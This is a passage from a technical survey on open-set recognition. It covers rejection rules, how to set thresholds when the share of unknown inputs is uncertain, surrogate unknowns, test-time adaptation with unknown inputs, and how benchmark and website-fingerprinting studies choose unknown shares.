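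Chow's rule can fail on unknown inputs because m describes only the choice among known classes. For example, the car that a cat-and-dog classifier labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.95 might have a density ratio of 50, while a blurred photograph of a cat might have m = 0.6 and a density ratio of 0.1. At π = 0.1, the best rule rejects the car, because 50 is more than 0.95 × 9, and accepts the cat, because 0.1 is less than 0.6 × 9. Chow's rule cannot do both, because any threshold on m that rejects the car also rejects the cat.

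Narasimhan and colleagues show that Chow's rule can be arbitrarily bad, using a case where every known class is equally likely for every input. With four known classes, m is 0.25 whether an input has a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of being unknown, so Chow's rule has to accept every input or reject every input. This case is extreme, since a classifier that can't tell the known classes apart would be of little use anyway.

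They also state that the best open-set rule rejects an input when its confidence is *higher* than a threshold. This would be the opposite of Chow's rule if the threshold were fixed, but it changes from input to input, and the condition simplifies to rejecting inputs whose probability of being unknown exceeds a fixed level. The rule therefore doesn't imply that confident labels are more suspicious than hesitant ones.

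Franc and colleagues give a more natural example of failure, in which the inputs are numbers on a line. Three known classes follow bell curves centred at −1, 1 and 3. The unknown inputs cluster tightly around 3, where a classifier is confident of the third class. The task is to accept at least 70 percent of known inputs and at most 20 percent of unknown ones. No threshold on m achieves both. A threshold on the density ratio alone does, with an error rate of 15.7 percent on the accepted known inputs. The best weighted sum of 1 − m and g lowers that error rate to 13.3 percent. The two scores had the same AUROC, 0.88, so AUROC would not have revealed the improvement.

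### Estimating the density ratio

Real systems have to estimate both m and g. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two estimators. The black-box estimator uses the largest softmax probability as its estimate of m and derives g from any existing detection score, so it needs no unknown inputs for training. The loss-based estimator also learns from a "wild" sample, an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown inputs that a system might collect in use. It trains an extra output to distinguish the wild sample from known training data, then corrects for the known inputs in the wild sample.

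The correction relies on a second set of inputs that certainly belong to known classes and that no unknown input could resemble. In the experiments, this set was a random selection of ordinary known images. Unknown inputs that are similar to a known class may look like some of those images, and the correction will then be inaccurate.

The black-box estimator had mixed results on ImageNet. The test sets contained equal numbers of known and unknown images. Performance was measured by the area under a risk-coverage curve, where lower is better and accepting an unknown image counted three times as much as a wrong label. One version based g on the residual score, which measures how much of an input's internal features lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. It beat softmax confidence on five of eight unknown sets (0.191 against 0.227 on Places, for example) but did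 worse on the other three (0.378 against 0.325 on ImageNet-O). A version that based g on the overall size of the features did worse than softmax confidence on all eight. The optimal formula therefore doesn't guarantee a better system if the estimate of g is poor, and Chow's rule has the advantage of not needing that estimate.

### What to fix instead of the unknown share

An operator who doesn't know π can fix some other quantity and set the threshold to meet it.

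| Approach | What the user fixes | Needs π? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-based model, Franc and colleagues | The cost of each outcome | Yes |
| Bounded TPR-FPR model, Franc and colleagues | A minimum TPR and a maximum FPR | No |
| Bounded precision-recall model, Franc and colleagues | A minimum TPR and a minimum share of known inputs among those accepted | Yes |
| Rejection budget, Narasimhan and colleagues | A maximum share of all inputs rejected and a relative cost | Yes |
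| *SCOD* | A minimum TPR and a relative cost | No |
| Recall threshold, Xia and Bouganis | The share of correctly labelled known inputs to accept | No |

The bounded TPR-FPR model selects, from the systems that meet both limits, the one with the lowest error rate on accepted known inputs. Each of these rates is computed on only known or only unknown inputs, so the same system is best at every unknown share. However, the user has no control over what fraction of the accepted inputs is unknown. With a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.20, unknown inputs make up 0.3 percent of the accepted ones when π is 0.01, and 72 percent when π is 0.90. It may also be impossible to meet both limits, as it was for the threshold on m.

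The bounded precision-recall model directly controls the composition of the accepted inputs, so the threshold again depends on the unknown share, π. Suppose the user wants a TPR of 0.70 and wants at least 90 percent of accepted inputs to be known. The highest FPR that allows this is 0.70 when π is 0.10, 0.23 when π is 0.25, and 0.08 when π is 0.50. If an operator set the threshold for a share of 0.10 and the actual share was 0.50, half of the accepted inputs could be unknown.

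A rejection budget suits a team that can review only a limited number of inputs a day. If the team can review 10 percent of the stream and 30 percent of the stream is unknown, the system has to accept at least two thirds of the unknown inputs, however good its detector is.

*SCOD*, by the same three researchers as the reject-option models, keeps the minimum TPR but replaces the limit on FPR with a relative cost c between 0 and 1. The best system minimises

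(1 − c)·(error rate on accepted known inputs) + c·FPR

The paper presents independence from π as an advantage over formulations that limit the total share of accepted inputs. The independence is real in the sense that nobody has to enter a value for π. But someone has to choose c, and a sensible choice depends on π. The best score under this formulation is

(1 − m) + [c·TPR_min/(1 − c)]·g

When c is 0.5 and the minimum TPR is 0.90, the weight on g is 0.9. Under the cost-based rule with ε₂ − ε₃ = 1, the weight on g is π/(1 − π), which equals 0.9 when π is 0.47. A user who chooses c = 0.5 as a neutral value therefore weighs doubtful labels against suspected unknown inputs as if nearly half the stream were unknown. If the true share is 1 percent, the same costs would call for a weight of about 0.01. Either weight lets the system reject a tenth of known inputs, but with the larger one it will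 tend to reject unusual-looking inputs it would have labelled correctly and keep ordinary-looking ones it gets wrong.

Xia and Bouganis evaluate systems at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of the known inputs the system classifies correctly. An operator can find this threshold using only labelled known inputs. It fixes CCR at 0.95·A, which was about 0.77 for their ResNet-50 network, but does not control URR. When applied to softmax confidence, it accepted 27 percent of the unknown inputs taken from colonoscopy videos and 60 percent of those from classes similar to the known ones.

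An operator who can give a range for π can prepare for the worst case within it. Take the lenient and strict systems from the comparison of open-set accuracies, with a CCR of 0.92 and a URR of 0.40 against a CCR of 0.80 and a URR of 0.85, and treat them as one system at two thresholds. As the unknown share rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the lenient threshold's open-set accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.71, while the strict threshold's rises from 0.81 to 0.82. The strict threshold is at most 6 points less accurate than the better choice, while the lenient one can be 11 points less accurate. An operator who wants to limit the largest possible loss should therefore choose the strict threshold.

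With no information about the unknown share π, the worst possible open-set accuracy is the smaller of CCR and URR. Raising the threshold θ lowers CCR and raises URR, so worst-case accuracy is highest where the two are equal.

### Why the threshold needs surrogate unknowns

An operator can measure CCR at every threshold with labelled known inputs, but measuring URR requires unknown inputs. Without URR, the operator can't find the threshold that maximises open-set accuracy, meets a limit on FPR, or makes CCR and URR equal. The unknown inputs that the system will receive are not yet available, so the operator has to estimate URR with other unknown inputs, called surrogate unknowns.

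*SCOD* proves a general version of this point. No learning method trained only on known inputs can be guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to the best system for every distribution of unknown inputs, however much data it has. Two distributions of unknown inputs may call for different rejections, but a method trained on the same known inputs produces the same system for both. Such a method can still do well on the unknown inputs that actually occur, but this depends on an assumption about those inputs, which surrogate unknowns make explicit.

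The surrogates must be different from the unknown inputs in the test, or the test will be too easy. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, built this requirement into a scheme called OD-test, which uses three datasets:

1. A method learns from the training part of a source dataset, which supplies the known inputs.
2. It sets its threshold, and any other adjustable parameters, to separate held-out source images from a second dataset.
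3. The tester measures how accurately it separates further source images from a third dataset, which it has never seen.

The procedure averages the results of 308 experiments per method, covering all suitable combinations of datasets. Known and unknown inputs have equal weight, so random guessing scores 50 percent. The test covers only the decision to accept or reject, not the class labels.

An ordinary two-class network trained to tell the source from the second dataset gave the clearest result. Its accuracy was almost perfect on those two datasets but averaged 68 percent when the third replaced the second. If it still accepted nearly every known input, it must have rejected only a little over a third of the new unknown ones. In general, the usual two-dataset test overstated accuracy more for methods that had more freedom to adapt to the second dataset. Setting a single threshold allows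 much less of this adaptation than training a whole network.

The best method in OD-test, ODIN, averaged below 80 percent, and all methods scored between about 60 and 78 percent on the larger or more varied images. These figures describe the networks of the time and are now out of date, but the test's design is still relevant. Shafaei and colleagues deliberately kept the proportions of known and unknown inputs at 50/50 and left practitioners to adjust for the share of unknown inputs in their own applications and the harm those inputs cause.

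The loss-based estimator of Narasimhan and colleagues also depends on the choice of surrogates. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it performed best on five of seven test sets when the unknown images in its wild sample came from the same source as those in the test. When they came from a different source, it was best in only three of ten tests, and versions of the black-box estimator, which used no unknown images, were best in the other seven. A shortage of unknown images can't explain the difference, because they made up 90 percent of the mismatched wild samples and only 10 percent of the matched ones.

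### Operational open-set accuracy

OD-test leaves out both the labels and the unequal shares that an operator has to deal with. Cruz and colleagues included them in operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), which is open-set accuracy at a threshold chosen in advance. They designed it because measures such as AUROC give an engineer no threshold to use, although researchers disagree about whether a fair evaluation should rest on a single threshold. The main experiment of Cruz and colleagues went as follows:

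1. They combined a validation set of 10,000 known images from ImageNetV2, a later collection with the same classes as ImageNet, with a surrogate set of about 9,800 images from 21K-P Hard, whose classes closely resemble the known ones.
2. For each confidence score, they calculated open-set accuracy on these images at every possible threshold and kept the threshold with the highest value.
3. They applied that threshold, unchanged, to test sets that each combined 10,000 other known images with one of seven collections of unknown images.
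4. They repeated the test with five different sets of known images and averaged the results.

Their own score, PostMax, divides the largest logit by the magnitude of the network's internal feature vector. A curve fitted to correctly classified training images then turns the result into a probability. The division helps because unknown images tended to produce larger feature vectors than known ones in the networks they tested. PostMax had the highest OOSA on all seven collections with both networks in the main experiment. (Rabinowitz and colleagues have since reported better OSCR curves for COSTARR, which also uses a normalised logit.)

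The results are harder to compare across collections than across scores. With the network Hiera-H, PostMax had a higher OOSA on 21K-P Easy (0.818) than on Textures (0.764), a collection of close-up patterns, but a lower AUROC (0.86 against 0.93). The numbers of unknown images, 50,000 in 21K-P Easy and about 5,160 in Textures, may explain this reversal, but only if the weight on known images follows the image counts. Cruz and colleagues state that they weighted by count "in most of our experiments", without listing the exceptions.

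The published figures let us test whether the main table is one of the exceptions. All seven results use the same threshold and the same known images, so they must share one CCR, which Cruz and colleagues don't report. If the weights follow the counts, each assumed value of CCR implies a URR for every collection. CCR must be at least 0.65, because a lower value would put the URR on iNaturalist above 1. The last column assumes a CCR of 0.67.

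| Unknown images | π | OOSA, PostMax | AUROC | Implied URR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.64 | 0.864 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Textures | 0.34 | 0.764 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| SUN | 0.50 | 0.795 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Places | 0.50 | 0.785 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| NINCO | 0.37 | 0.740 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 21K-P Easy | 0.83 | 0.818 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The main table almost certainly uses count weights, because the implied URRs then fall in the same order as the AUROCs. With equal weights, the URR on 21K-P Easy would have to be 11 points higher than on Textures, although AUROC and FPR at 95 percent TPR are both better on Textures.

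On this reading, the unequal shares explain the whole reversal. If each test set had contained equal numbers of known and unknown images, PostMax would have scored 0.81 on Textures and 0.76 on 21K-P Easy. But if CCR were above about 0.73, the threshold would have rejected a smaller fraction of the Textures images than of the 21K-P Easy images, and the shares would explain only part of the gap. A CCR that high is unlikely because it would be inconsistent with the order of the AUROCs.

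Under count weights, PostMax also did worse on 21K-P Easy than rejecting every image, which would have scored 0.833. This is partly because Cruz and colleagues chose the threshold on a set where about half the inputs were unknown, so it suited a rule that rejects an input when g exceeds m. At an unknown share of 0.83, the best rule rejects when g exceeds one fifth of m. The best PostMax threshold for the actual test set would have scored at least 0.833, since a high enough threshold rejects everything.

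### A threshold tuned to the wrong unknowns

Cruz and colleagues' experiment with lower weights on known images also shows what happens when an operator sets the threshold for one unknown share and encounters a different one, if the test sets kept their average unknown share of 0.53. The five weights match the proportions from combining 10,000 known images with 10, 20, 50, 80 and 100 percent of the 49,000 images in 21K-P Hard, so the researchers probably varied the number of surrogates.

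| Unknown share assumed for the threshold | PostMax | Softmax probability | Largest raw logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

All three scores do best when the assumed share is close to the actual average. An error of about 20 points in either direction lowers PostMax's accuracy by only two or three points. The raw logit's accuracy falls by three points when the assumed share is too low and by 18 when it is too high.

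The repeated 0.53 again means that the threshold rejects everything. At an assumed share of 0.80, accepting any inputs is worthwhile only if CCR is more than four times FPR at some threshold. The surrogates resembled the known classes so closely that apparently no threshold on softmax probability met this condition, so the procedure selected one that rejects everything. Most of the test images were easier to reject than the surrogates, so a usable threshold existed, but nobody could have found it using those surrogates and an assumed share of 0.80.

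Cruz and colleagues also reversed the roles of the two 21K-P collections. They set thresholds on 50,000 known images and the 50,000 images of 21K-P Easy, then tested on ImageNetV2 and the 49,000 images of 21K-P Hard. With Hiera-H, PostMax had an OOSA of 0.634 and softmax probability had 0.673, while rejecting every image would have scored 0.831. PostMax ranked the images better, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.73, but its threshold was less suitable for hard unknown images after being set on easy ones. The figures imply that it rejected only about 60 percent of the hard unknown images.

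Cruz and colleagues conclude from these experiments that harder surrogates generally lead to better performance. But on five of the other six collections, all of which appear in both experiments, PostMax with Hiera-H scored higher with easy surrogates, including 0.813 against 0.764 on Textures. The known test images also changed, so the surrogates may not explain the whole difference. Still, a difference in this direction is expected, because hard surrogates lead to a strict threshold, which loses some correct labels in order to reject near unknowns. If the unknowns in use are mostly textures and wild plants, that threshold loses more correct labels than necessary.

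## Can unknown inputs make a classifier worse on known ones?

A frozen classifier that judges inputs one at a time keeps the same closed-set accuracy, CCR and URR whatever the unknown share π, but a classifier that keeps learning from its inputs may not. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial blur, fog, grain and other damage. The frozen network labelled 81.7 percent of them correctly. With Tent, a method that adjusts the network during use, closed-set accuracy was 85.9 percent when every image was known, 4.2 points above the frozen network, but 79.4 percent when half the images were unknown pictures of house numbers, 2.3 points below it.

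### How test-time adaptation works

Tent is a form of test-time adaptation, which updates a trained classifier on the unlabelled inputs it has to classify so that it can cope with covariate shift, such as fog. It can improve accuracy substantially when all inputs belong to known classes. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), Tent raised a network's average accuracy on the most severe version of CIFAR-10-C from 56.5 to 81.4 percent.

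Tent processes the stream in batches, often of 64 to 200 inputs:

1. The network normalises its internal features. It subtracts the batch's mean from each feature and divides by the batch's standard deviation, whereas a frozen network uses values stored during training.
2. The network calculates the class probabilities p for each input and their entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability.
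3. Tent slightly changes the scale and shift that the network applies after each normalisation, in the direction that lowers the batch's average entropy.
4. The next batch passes through the changed network.

Unknown inputs enter the first step through the mean and variance. Suppose a feature has variance σ² among both known and unknown inputs, but a mean of μ_K among known ones and μ_U among unknown ones. For the whole batch,

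mean = (1 − π)·μ_K + π·μ_U

variance = σ² + π(1 − π)·(μ_U − μ_K)²

Let σ be 1, μ_K be 0 and μ_U be 4. A typical known input has a feature value of 0. That value stays at 0 if every input in the batch is known, but shifts to −0.5 if a quarter of them are unknown, −0.89 if half are and −1.5 if three quarters are. Later layers may then give the same input a different label.

Unknown inputs also affect the third step. Lowering the entropy of the network's prediction for a foggy image of a cat is useful if its top label is usually right. If a cat-and-dog classifier is shown a car, lowering the entropy only increases its confidence in a wrong label, and it then uses the new scales and shifts on every later image of a cat or dog.

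Zhao and colleagues explain why this also harms rejection. Tent doesn't change the weights of the final layer, so the easiest way to lower entropy is to make the feature vectors longer, which multiplies all the logits. Doubling the car's logits from 1 and −2 to 2 and −4 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.998. Zhao and colleagues found that feature vectors grew for known and unknown images alike, so the growth doesn't help separate them. In the test with house numbers, Tent's AUROC was 0.654, compared with 0.779 for the frozen network.

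A few unknown inputs can have a large effect. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, found that unknown images often produced gradients, which determine the size of an update, ten times as large as those from known images. They applied Tent to CLIP in three ways, here with house numbers as the unknown images:

| Images used for updates | CCR | URR |
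|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0.836 | 0.984 |
| Known images only | 0.908 | 0.970 |
| Images that passed a confidence threshold | 0.872 | 0.529 |
| All images | 0.817 | 0.431 |

Updating on known images only isn't possible in practice, because it requires knowing which images are known. The threshold preserved some of the gain in CCR, but the system still accepted nearly half of the unknown images.

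Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, on CIFAR-100-C, helps to separate the effects of normalisation and entropy minimisation. When they raised the unknown share from 0.17 to 0.50, the area under the OSCR curve stayed at 0.40 for the frozen network. It fell from 0.499 to 0.471 for a method that only recalculates the batch statistics, and from 0.477 to 0.422 for Tent. The drop without entropy minimisation was therefore about half as large as Tent's.

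### Batches with 25, 50 and 75 percent unknown inputs

*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) varied the share of unknown images on a larger scale. The known images were ImageNet photographs with 15 types of severe damage, and the unknown ones were ImageNet-O photographs damaged in the same ways. A ResNet-50 network processed them in batches of 64 and kept its updates when the type of damage changed.

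Some of the methods tested are designed to limit the harm from unknown inputs. SAR ignores inputs with high entropy or unstable gradients, and OSTTA ignores inputs whose confidence falls after an update. UniEnt, introduced in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), divides each batch into presumed known and presumed unknown inputs, then lowers entropy on the first group and raises it on the second.

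| Method | Accuracy on known images, π = 0.25 | π = 0.50 | π = 0.75 | AUROC, π = 0.25 | AUROC, π = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Tent | 7.2% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 0.452 | 0.392 |
| UniEnt | 36.7% | 35.5% | 32.4% | 0.472 | 0.536 |
| OSTTA | 40.1% | 38.3% | 35.0% | 0.438 | 0.419 |
| SAR, batch normalisation | 29.6% | 26.3% | 18.4% | 0.414 | 0.438 |

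Every adaptive method labelled fewer known images correctly as the share of unknown images rose. When that share rose from 25 to 75 percent, OSTTA lost about an eighth of its correct labels and SAR lost more than a third, which left SAR no better than the frozen network.

The formula (1 − π)·A still gives accuracy without rejection, but A now depends on π. For SAR, the A measured with 25 percent unknown inputs would give an accuracy of 7.4 percent when 75 percent are unknown, whereas the correct figure is 4.6 percent.

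Some of the decline may instead come from the network having fewer useful examples in each update. In a batch of 64, raising the unknown share from 25 to 75 percent reduces the number of known images from 48 to 16. The size of SAR's decline is also uncertain, because Li and Shelhamer report its accuracy at a 50 percent unknown share as 26.3 percent in one table and 31.0 percent in another.

Tent's poor results are due more to long adaptation than to unknown images. Its accuracy was 9.6 percent, about half the frozen network's, even on a stream with no unknown images.

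UniEnt's AUROC rose from 0.472 to 0.536 as the unknown share increased, although Li and Shelhamer write that all detection metrics consistently worsen. Both scores are close to chance, which is 0.5, so neither would be useful to an operator. Even the frozen network scored below chance, which is less surprising given that ImageNet-O is made up of images that models label confidently.

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, tested mixes of CIFAR-10-C and images of house numbers, with the unknown house numbers making up 10 to 90 percent of the inputs. Their method, UAPA, chooses which inputs to learn from by combining the network's uncertainty with each input's similarity to the known classes. Its OSCR area was stable up to a 70 percent share of unknown images and fell at 90 percent. This stability may depend on the unknown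 images being easy to recognise as unknown. UAPA's AUROC was 0.962 when half the images were house numbers, but 0.643 in a test where the known and unknown classes were closer in meaning.

### Normalisation within a single input

Group normalisation and layer normalisation calculate the mean and variance within each input, so other inputs in the batch can't affect these statistics. Unknown inputs can then reduce accuracy on known ones only through the updates. In Li and Shelhamer's tests of SAR, a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation lost 11 points of accuracy as the share of unknown inputs rose from 25 to 75 percent, and one with group normalisation lost 7. The accuracy of a vision transformer with layer normalisation stayed between 53.7 and 55.6 percent. The two ResNets make the fairer comparison, because the transformer also has a different architecture.

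Processing one input at a time also keeps unknown inputs out of the statistics for known ones, but a single input gives little information about the mean and variance of the stream (*The Batch Size Can Be One*, 2026). On foggy ImageNet photographs, recent adaptation methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs.

### Unknown inputs in separate batches

Unknown inputs may arrive in bursts instead of being spread evenly through the stream. Li and Shelhamer simulated this by placing one, two or three batches of unknown images between successive batches of known ones. They concluded that the methods were highly sensitive to mixed batches but largely insensitive to separate ones. However, one unknown batch per known batch is an unknown share of 50 percent, and three is a share of 75 percent, so this test covered a narrower range than the one with mixed batches. At equal shares, the results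 for two of the methods are almost identical:

| Method | π = 0.50, mixed | π = 0.50, separate | π = 0.75, mixed | π = 0.75, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSTTA | 38.3% | 37.8% | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| UniEnt | 35.5% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 32.5% |

A batch of only known images has uncontaminated statistics, so for these two methods most of the harm probably came from the updates. Contaminated statistics may matter more when the unknown images look less like the known ones, as in Zhao and colleagues' test, because such images shift the batch mean further. SAR with batch normalisation doesn't fit this pattern. With separate batches, its accuracy was 13.9 percent at a share of 50 percent and 19.2 percent at 75 percent.

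### Near and far unknowns during adaptation

Far unknowns often lowered accuracy on known inputs more than near unknowns did, although near unknowns are usually harder to reject. On damaged ImageNet photographs, OSTTA's accuracy was 40.6 percent with no unknown images, 38.3 percent with ImageNet-O images (near unknowns) and 35.2 percent with textures (far unknowns). Li and Shelhamer suggest that what a network learns from similar images may transfer to the known classes, or at least not interfere with them.

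Adaptation can make far unknowns harder to detect than near ones, which resemble the known classes more closely. The frozen CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.78 against both house numbers (far) and CIFAR-100 images (near). After adaptation with Tent, AUROC fell to 0.70 against the house numbers and 0.77 against the CIFAR-100 images.

UniEnt's accuracy on known CIFAR-10-C images rose from 83.8 percent with no unknown images present to 84.7 percent with house numbers and 85.6 percent with CIFAR-100 images. Zhao and colleagues also found an increase with house numbers, and attribute the lower accuracy when all images are known to raising entropy on known images. In *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2025) observed this mistake directly when UniEnt treated more than half of the known images as unknown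 on CIFAR-100-C mixed with textures.

Their other results conflict with a simple rule based on how closely the unknown images resemble the known ones. With Tent on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on known images was 78 percent when the unknown images were house numbers, 66 percent when they were textures and 49 percent when they were photographs of places.

How a classifier is adapted may matter even more than which unknown images are used. Three of the papers tested Tent on CIFAR-100-C with house numbers as the unknown images, and the frozen network scored 53.25 percent in all three. Tent's accuracy on known images was 55 percent for Zhao and colleagues, 50 percent for Hu and colleagues, and 21 percent for Lee, Lee and Lee. Different settings, such as batch size, probably explain the gap.

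### Re-weighting results from an adaptive system

Li and Shelhamer also measured how well each method rejects unknown inputs with its own filter. On an equal mix of CIFAR-10-C and house numbers, Tent, which never rejects, had a CCR of 0.853 and a URR of 0. UniEnt had a CCR of 0.685 and a URR of 0.770. If these rates were fixed, the two methods would have equal open-set accuracy when

π / (1 − π) = (0.853 − 0.685) / 0.770

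which gives π = 0.18. Tent would be more accurate below that share and UniEnt above it.

The calculation is unreliable because both methods adapted to batches where half the images were unknown. On a fully known stream, Tent's closed-set accuracy was 2.7 points higher and UniEnt's was 0.8 points lower. If CCR changed by the same amounts, the two methods would tie at an unknown share of 0.21. UniEnt's URR could also change, because its filter always divides a batch into two groups. When few inputs are unknown, the presumed unknown group may consist mostly of badly damaged known images. An operator who expects an unknown share near 0.2 would have to run both methods at that share to learn which is better.

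### Thresholds that depend on the stream

The rates can depend on π even if the classifier is frozen, because some systems use the stream to set the rejection threshold. Cao and colleagues chose the threshold that splits recent confidence scores into two groups with the least variation within each group. Frozen CLIP's CCR on CIFAR-10 images was 0.836 when they were mixed with house numbers and 0.817 when they were mixed with photographs of places. A fixed threshold would have given the same CCR on the same known images, so the difference probably comes from the change in threshold.

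Scaling scores within a batch has a similar effect. One component of UAPA's score rescales uncertainty so that the least certain input in the batch gets a value of about 1 and the most certain gets 0. Suppose the uncertainties in a batch range from 0.2 to 0.5. An input with an uncertainty of 0.4 gets a scaled value of 0.67, so a system that used this component alone with a threshold of 0.5 would reject it. If an unknown input with an uncertainty of 1.0 joins the batch, the first input's scaled value drops to 0.25 and the system accepts it.

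Cao and colleagues' own solution keeps CLIP frozen and trains only a separate detector on the stream. Because CLIP doesn't change, unknown inputs can't lower closed-set accuracy, although they can still change CCR by changing which known inputs the detector accepts. The detector tended to reject many known inputs when the stream had no unknown ones. Cao and colleagues therefore add images of random noise to the stream so that the detector always has some unknown inputs to learn from.

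## What unknown shares do benchmarks use, and what do deployed systems meet?

The unknown shares in the image tests described so far depended on how researchers built the tests. None came from counting the inputs a deployed system receives.

| Test | Unknown share | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| Roady and colleagues, ImageNet and Places | 0.50 | Equal numbers of images |
| Shafaei and colleagues, OD-test | 0.50 | Equal weights, chosen deliberately |
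| Bui and colleagues, traffic signs | 0.61 | 20,000 photographs added to 12,600 signs |
| Cruz and colleagues, seven collections | 0.34 to 0.83 | The size of each collection |
| Li and Shelhamer, test-time adaptation | 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 | Varied on purpose |
| Hu and colleagues, test-time adaptation | 0.10 to 0.90 | Varied on purpose |

Benchmarks can sensibly use equal numbers of known and unknown inputs if the paper reports CCR and URR separately, because readers can then calculate open-set accuracy for any other share of unknowns. Equal numbers do more harm when researchers also tune the system on that mix, because readers can't recalculate the results for a different threshold.

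Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, chose their threshold at one unknown share and tested at another. They used three datasets from industrial control systems and made a random half of the classes unknown. They split inputs from known classes into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 3:1:1, and inputs from unknown classes into validation and test sets in the ratio 1:4. A class of 100 inputs would therefore contribute 20 validation inputs and 20 test inputs if it was known, and 20 and 80 if it was unknown. If the classes were equal in size, the unknown share was 0.50 in the validation set and 0.80 in the test set, where rejecting every input would have given an accuracy of 0.80. The paper cites earlier work for the split and doesn't relate it to the traffic of any working control system.

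### Openness and class counts

Openness counts classes, but if every class has the same number of test inputs, it also determines the unknown share. In the form that Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz use, with C_train known classes and C_test classes in the whole test,

openness = 1 − √(2·C_train / (C_train + C_test)) = 1 − √(2(1 − π) / (2 − π))

Even then, openness is much lower than the unknown share. When half the inputs are unknown, openness is 18 percent, and when 90 percent are unknown, it is 57 percent. A reader who took openness to be the percentage of unknown inputs would badly underestimate that percentage.

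When classes differ in size, openness is a poor guide to the unknown share. The earlier pairing of handwritten digits with written characters has an openness of 85 percent, which would mean an unknown share of 0.99 if the classes were equally large, but the share is about 0.20. Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz add that in real use people know only one of these quantities, the number of known classes, so a method's default settings shouldn't depend on openness.

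Counting people instead of images causes a similar problem in biometrics. Pilarek, Musialek and Górska (2026), in *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning*, tested systems that identify people by the veins in their fingers, wrists or hands. They typically treated 70 percent of the people in a dataset as known and 30 percent as unknown. Their largest dataset has 600 fingers with about ten images each, so 420 fingers would be known and 180 unknown. They reserved only 30 percent of the known identities for testing and kept seven of each finger's ten images for enrolment, which leaves 126 known fingers with three images each, or 378 test images. If the test also included all 1,800 images of the unknown fingers, the unknown share would be 0.83. It would be 0.30 if the test instead used three images of each of the 600 fingers.

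### Website fingerprinting and the base rate

Website fingerprinting researchers have argued about the unknown share for years. The Tor network hides which websites people visit by passing their encrypted traffic through three relays, but an eavesdropper near the user can still see the timing and direction of the packets. In a website fingerprinting attack, the eavesdropper trains a classifier to recognise a list of monitored pages from these patterns. The monitored pages are the known classes, and a visit to any other page is an unknown input.

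Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, made the share an explicit part of the score. His r is the number of unknown visits per known visit, or π/(1 − π), and r-precision is the fraction of alerts that name the right page at that ratio:

r-precision = CCR / (TPR + r·FPR)

This is selective accuracy with the top and bottom divided by 1 − π. (Papers in this field use "TPR" and "recall" for what is here called CCR, and count monitored visits given the wrong label separately.)

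Wang collected 500 visits to each of 100 monitored pages and one visit to each of 50,000 other pages, so half of his data was unknown. He then calculated the precision of six published attacks at ratios of 10 and 1,000 unknown visits to each monitored visit. For k-fingerprinting, which uses a random forest, precision was 0.53 at 10 to 1 and 0.014, or one correct alert in 73, at 1,000 to 1. The two precision values imply a precision of about 0.81 on an equal mix, so the attack would look fairly reliable on the data as collected.

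Wang attributed the low precision to optimising the attacks for recall. He added a step that rejects a label when competing pages match the traffic almost as well. With this step, k-fingerprinting identified only 32 percent of monitored visits but raised no false alarms on the 50,000 other pages. He estimated that its precision would be at least 0.78 if unmonitored visits outnumbered monitored ones 1,000 to 1.

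Even with no false alarms, the experiment couldn't support a much higher precision. After zero errors in 50,000 trials, the upper confidence limit on FPR is about 0.00008. Multiplying it by 1,000 gives up to 0.08 false alerts for every 0.32 correct ones. To show a precision of 0.95 at this ratio, Wang would have needed about 250,000 unknown visits with no false alarms. The limit also doesn't account for his reporting the best of several settings.

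When Wang held r at 10 and increased the number of unmonitored pages in the training set from 100 to 5,000, the precision of two attacks rose, though unevenly. Wang's results challenged the prevailing view that website fingerprinting fails in the open world. Earlier researchers had seen performance fall as they added unmonitored pages, but adding them had also raised r.

Other researchers recognised the problem but did not fully solve it. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018), which introduced a neural-network attack, warned that TPR and FPR alone could mislead when the numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits were very unequal. It recommended precision-recall curves, as did *RegulaTor* (2020), a paper on defences. Both used a test set with 9,500 monitored and 20,000 unmonitored visits, an unknown share of 0.68. Precision measured on that set applies only when there are about two unmonitored visits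 for every monitored one. An attacker who faces 1,000 unmonitored visits for every monitored one would learn more from the FPR, which can be used in the formula to calculate precision at any ratio.

### Real traffic and the 10-to-1 ratio

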